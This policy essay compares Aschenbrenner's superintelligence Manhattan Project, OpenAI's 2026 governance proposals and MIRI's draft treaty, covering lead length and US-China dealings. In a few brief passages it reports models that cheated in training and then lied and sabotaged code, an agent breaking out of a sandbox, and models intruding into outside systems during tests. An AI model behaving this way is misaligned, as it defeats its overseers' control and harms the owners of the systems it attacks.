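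The subtraction also counts all months equally, which would be wrong during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner says a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it, so a four-month deficit could be much more dangerous than it sounds.

Six months also has to be long enough to work out how to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner regards this as a hard engineering problem that researchers can probably solve with methods already in view. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges that this is probably the claim that has aged worst. It cites research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to lie and sabotage code. This doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, but it makes six months look like a guess.

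### Does the plan create the race?

Deogin accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to bring about the race he claims only to predict. Deogin relies on a 2023 thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Sears found that they tended to fail when each government treated the threat as a matter of national survival, because beating the rival then mattered more than removing the danger. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity".

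According to the same essay, the United States would probably never give up any of its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. An organisation that has raised trillions of dollars by warning of defeat may find it hard to say there is now time to stop. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the 18 months are useful only to a government willing to give up the other six months.

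Stephen Clare replied below the essay that Deogin had written as if countries simply choose between stories, when they also face incentives. If a treaty really is unstable, he said, a more cooperative story won't fix it. Deogin admitted missing Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties and saw "some merit" in it, but still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed cooperation with far too little argument. Clare agreed with that criticism but added that Deogin would have to show that seeking cooperation is safer overall, since a failed attempt has risks too.

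Later events fit parts of both views. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. Aschenbrenner's language had become normal in Washington, but that doesn't prove he introduced it, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

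### Would China wait to lose?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could bring total dominance, so they expect rivals to stop anyone who tries for it. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival getting close would start by spying. It could then quietly sabotage the training run through insiders or hackers, attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

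They think an American Manhattan Project would be an easy target. Satellites could see the site, and many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. Putting the data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long and would not protect against insiders. An attack is plausible, given the attack on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates.

Aschenbrenner himself sees the danger. He writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and he wants to protect the data centres from sabotage and attack. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he also favours threatening nuclear retaliation to deter strikes on them. That threat might deter a country that can live with losing, but it is less reliable against one that believes his first claim, that losing means being permanently at the winner's mercy.

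The timing of his deal makes this worse. If the United States makes the offer early, China may refuse because it still hopes to win. If the United States waits until victory is clear, China will have had months in which an attack looked like its last chance. Aschenbrenner does not say how to recognise the right moment between the two, or how to make sure China recognises it too.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't trust a treaty either. They say a voluntary halt would be "toothless" without a way to verify it, and they rely on the threat of sabotage instead. That threat only works if each side knows how close the other is to superintelligence, and an overestimate or an underestimate could be disastrous.

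### His political forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted much of the technology, including AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks and the huge spending on data centres. His political forecasts have been less accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026, and the table adds later evidence on the first two.

| Forecast | When he expected it | What has happened |
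|---|---|---|
| Washington debates an AI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Came true early, from 2024 |
| The government runs the Project and the leading labs merge into it | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not by late 2026 |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | With the Project | Not by May 2026 |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | With the Project | Not by May 2026 |

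The plan has had some partial successes. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, signed a $200 million defence contract, and its Claude became the first AI model cleared for classified networks. These deals tie the companies more closely to the government, but the companies still compete with one another and run themselves.

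On security, Washington for a time did the opposite of what Aschenbrenner had urged. It scrapped a rule limiting the spread of AI chips in May 2025, approved large shipments to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia that November, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell better chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. These decisions went against his assumption that a government that understood the stakes would keep its advantage.

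Aschenbrenner's deadline for the Project runs until 2028, so he could still be right. In late 2026 people were still arguing about whether it should happen. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed the idea in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) demanded it in October. Ackerman, like Aschenbrenner, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but he wants to take it away from the American "oligarchs" who own it.

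## Where the two plans part, and what the evidence shows

Altman and Aschenbrenner both want the United States to lead in AI, with secure labs, far more chips and power plants, and a coalition of allies behind the American effort. They disagree about whether to share the technology early, whether a company or the government should control the strongest systems, and when to negotiate with China. Their plans also require American leads of very different lengths.

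### Sharing the technology or guarding it

Altman recruits coalition members by offering them American AI. Aschenbrenner would keep the most capable systems in the United States until the danger has passed, then share their peaceful benefits.

In July 2026, as in 2024, Altman presented a choice between democracies spreading the benefits of AI and authoritarian governments using it to entrench themselves. In *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Stan (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's wish for tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation (training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one), according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

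In an October interview with Politico, published in a condensed Chinese version as Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman objected to controls that treat AI chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He argued that blocking hardware will not solve the long-term problem because a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another by cable. He wanted the United States to have the strongest models and the most computing power, but not to be the only country that benefits.

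He is right that weights travel more easily than centrifuges, but training a model still takes chips, which export controls restrict. The ease of moving weights is also a reason to guard them as closely as Aschenbrenner wants.

Distillation is a harder problem for Altman. Anyone who can buy access to a strong model can collect its answers and use them to train a competitor, so selling American AI widely helps rivals catch up. Altman told Politico that OpenAI could restrict what customers do with its models, but that this would spoil the open-ended uses that make them valuable.

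OpenAI argues that countries will turn to Chinese AI if they can't get American AI, but they may choose Chinese models even when American ones are available. Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached frontier-level performance by the summer of 2026. A government can run it without a contract with any American AI company.

This makes access to American AI a weaker inducement than it was in 2024, but it supports OpenAI's decision to release open-weight models, since a country that wants control over its AI could then choose an American model. It is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the more the United States withholds, the more of the market it leaves to China. He could reply that market share will not decide who reaches superintelligence.

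Open weights also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that the most widely adopted models set everyone's standards. Beijing can't switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded. The weights might contain dangerous hidden flaws, but popularity alone gives China less power over users than the claim implies.

Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach "today's frontier" and become widely available. He concluded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safety rules for the strongest systems should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Aschenbrenner could accept Lehane's forecast, since he mainly wants to guard systems well beyond today's frontier.

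### Who commands the strongest systems

OpenAI wants companies to build and run the strongest systems while the government tests them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists things that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. Aschenbrenner gives similar reasons for putting the government in charge.

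OpenAI drew a much more limited conclusion from them. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A company could therefore release a model even if CAISI had told it the model was dangerous.

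By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and acknowledged that the leading labs "largely set their own rules" for the gravest risks. Altman had already talked with the White House about tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. According to Axios, he wanted government to hold those tools and decide when to use them, so that the decision would go through democratic processes.

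In practice OpenAI still makes those decisions. By its own account, the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off training environment. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own alignment evaluation, a check on whether a model stays within the limits its developers set. Both decisions look responsible, but outsiders have little way of knowing about cases where OpenAI chose to go ahead.

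The US government has already used more power than OpenAI's blueprint would give it, though far less than Aschenbrenner's Project would require. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Countries considering relying on American AI will have noticed how quickly they could lose access.

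Nobody has settled who is liable when a model does damage. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. When Politico asked whether OpenAI should bear unlimited liability for such acts, Altman replied that the industry needed new liability rules for what models do during training, and that policymakers should write them. Aschenbrenner's plan would make the government responsible, but a secret defence programme is much harder to hold to account than a company, which people can sue in open court.

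Altman's main objection to a single controlling body is political. He told Politico that AI could go wrong through loss of control, but also through too much power being concentrated in the name of safety, for example in a few companies, a few oligarchs, or a single superpower. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest".

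Aschenbrenner's Project would deliberately create a dominant actor. He would argue that an elected government is the safest available choice for that role, and that leaving the strongest systems with three or four companies also concentrates power. That argument is somewhat persuasive against OpenAI because it is one of those companies.

### When to deal with China

Aschenbrenner would make China an offer once the United States had clearly won. Altman wrote in 2024 that there was no third option besides a democratic future and an authoritarian one. In March 2025 OpenAI still told the White House that America was competing with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030".

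OpenAI's position then began to change. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that can improve itself. In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

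Altman backed pacing more firmly in September, after Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so AI companies could slow down together without legal risk. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or for Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* that OpenAI had begun writing "explicit safety cases", or reasoned arguments that a project is safe, before any training run it expected to raise capability significantly.

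The Trump administration was unconvinced, and Trump's position was now closer to Altman's 2024 article than Altman's own was. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quoted Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit" like a Trojan horse.

On 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier AI. One heading in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* reads "The United States should lead". News reports, including Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the effort as a coalition. The effort would work through CAISI, national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, not including China.

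Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, listed three subjects for the standards:

- how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, including how much research AI already does by itself inside a company
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI said explicitly that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. A member could therefore leave the coalition's rules out of its own law without breaking any obligation.

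In separate talks the weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed having their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Washington was also exploring a hotline. Such a channel might stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

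On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and that a lab prove its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. In 2023 OpenAI had argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", a line that readers picked out in the forum discussion *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*.

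OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The measure is convenient, but training a model to use tools or pursue long tasks can make it more capable without improving the score. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

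These statements change the 2024 position. OpenAI now supports, in principle, a third option: an agreement among rivals to limit AI. But it hasn't given up the rest of the argument. It still wants the United States to lead, and its *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes cooperation between safety institutes as a way for "democracies and like-minded nations" to share their evaluations. OpenAI has not explained how that group would fit with a global body that includes China.

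**Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have endorsed enforced nonproliferation after an American victory.** The closest Altman came was in July 2026, when he proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This resembles the outer group in Aschenbrenner's coalition, which also gets benefits in return for obeying rules. But Altman did not ask members to give up their own superintelligence projects, did not propose delaying the forum until after an American victory, and did not say how anyone would enforce its rules. His warning about a single superpower also suggests that he does not favor Aschenbrenner's plan.

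### A halt that both countries lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has proposed a more demanding third option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and bring the rest of the world into the agreement.

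The treaty would limit the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, which researchers count in *FLOP* (floating-point operations). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the proposed maximum, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the maximum. The treaty would still let people use existing AI.

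Aschenbrenner objects to any early treaty because he thinks each side would be tempted to sign it and then race ahead in secret. MIRI answers this in three ways.

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers would help to expose hidden data centres.
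2. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. A cheat would then have to do years of research in secret as well as the final training run, as MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues.
3. Neither country would have to trust the other or an international agency, because each could use its own intelligence services to check.

The second answer matters most. Aschenbrenner imagines both countries signing when they are months from superintelligence. If they stopped much earlier, a country that cheated would take longer to reach superintelligence, giving the other more time to notice.

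That answer gets weaker as AI improves. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and a secret team could use such agents too. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. A ban on research is also harder to check than a ban on large data centres, because a small research team doesn't draw gigawatts of power.

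MIRI compares its coalition to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Churchill's with the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison explains why enemies might cooperate, but Churchill and Stalin already agreed that Germany was a threat, while American and Chinese leaders would both have to believe in a danger that many experts dispute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will was missing in 2025 and that the treaty would give up America's technological lead.

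The table compares what the three plans would ask of China and other members.

| | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2026 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When China joins | After the United States has clearly won | Before anyone wins, as a member of a US-led body | At the start, as joint leader |
| What members give up | Their own superintelligence projects, except for the inner group | Nothing binding so far | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
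| Who checks | An agency modelled on the IAEA | Not specified | Both countries' intelligence services and a technical body |
| Response to cheating | The coalition's superior power | Not specified | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

### How long the lead is

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They cited Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models on benchmarks. In 2026 Axios described Kimi K3 as frontier-level, which doesn't suggest a wider gap, though it gave no figure in months. Neither account suggests a lead close to two years.

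Public comparisons cover only models that people can use, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the best models that each country has. American labs hold some back. Before OpenAI released Astra, for example, the company said an internal version had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so the real lead would be:

real lead = public gap + American labs' hidden progress − Chinese labs' hidden progress

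Suppose the public gap is six months, American labs are six months ahead of their public models, and Chinese labs are two months ahead of theirs. The real lead is then 6 + 6 − 2, or ten months. For it to reach 24 months, American labs would have to be hiding 18 more months of progress than Chinese labs.

Altman told Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best internal model of any Chinese company, but he said the gap was hard to express in months. He presumably knows OpenAI's models much better than his rivals', and he has a commercial reason to sound confident. Benchmarks, however, could understate the lead, since a developer can tune a model to do well on tests, or copy a stronger model's answers without matching it on unfamiliar work. The lead could therefore be much longer than six months, but there is no public evidence that it is two years.

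Aschenbrenner's plan needs a longer lead than the US has. He could blame Washington for ignoring him, selling chips abroad and leaving the labs poorly guarded, and he may be partly right. But his plan also allows for a safety pause of perhaps six months, which would use up a six-month lead unless China stopped as well. That weakens another argument he could make, that a few months will be enough to win once AI begins to improve itself.

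Altman needs less time because he hopes to gain influence by getting other countries to use American AI, and that does not require a decisive victory. But pacing uses up the lead in the same way. Altman and Brockman say they want shared rules so that careful labs do not fall behind, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If only American labs follow those rules, Chinese labs will gain whatever time the Americans give up.
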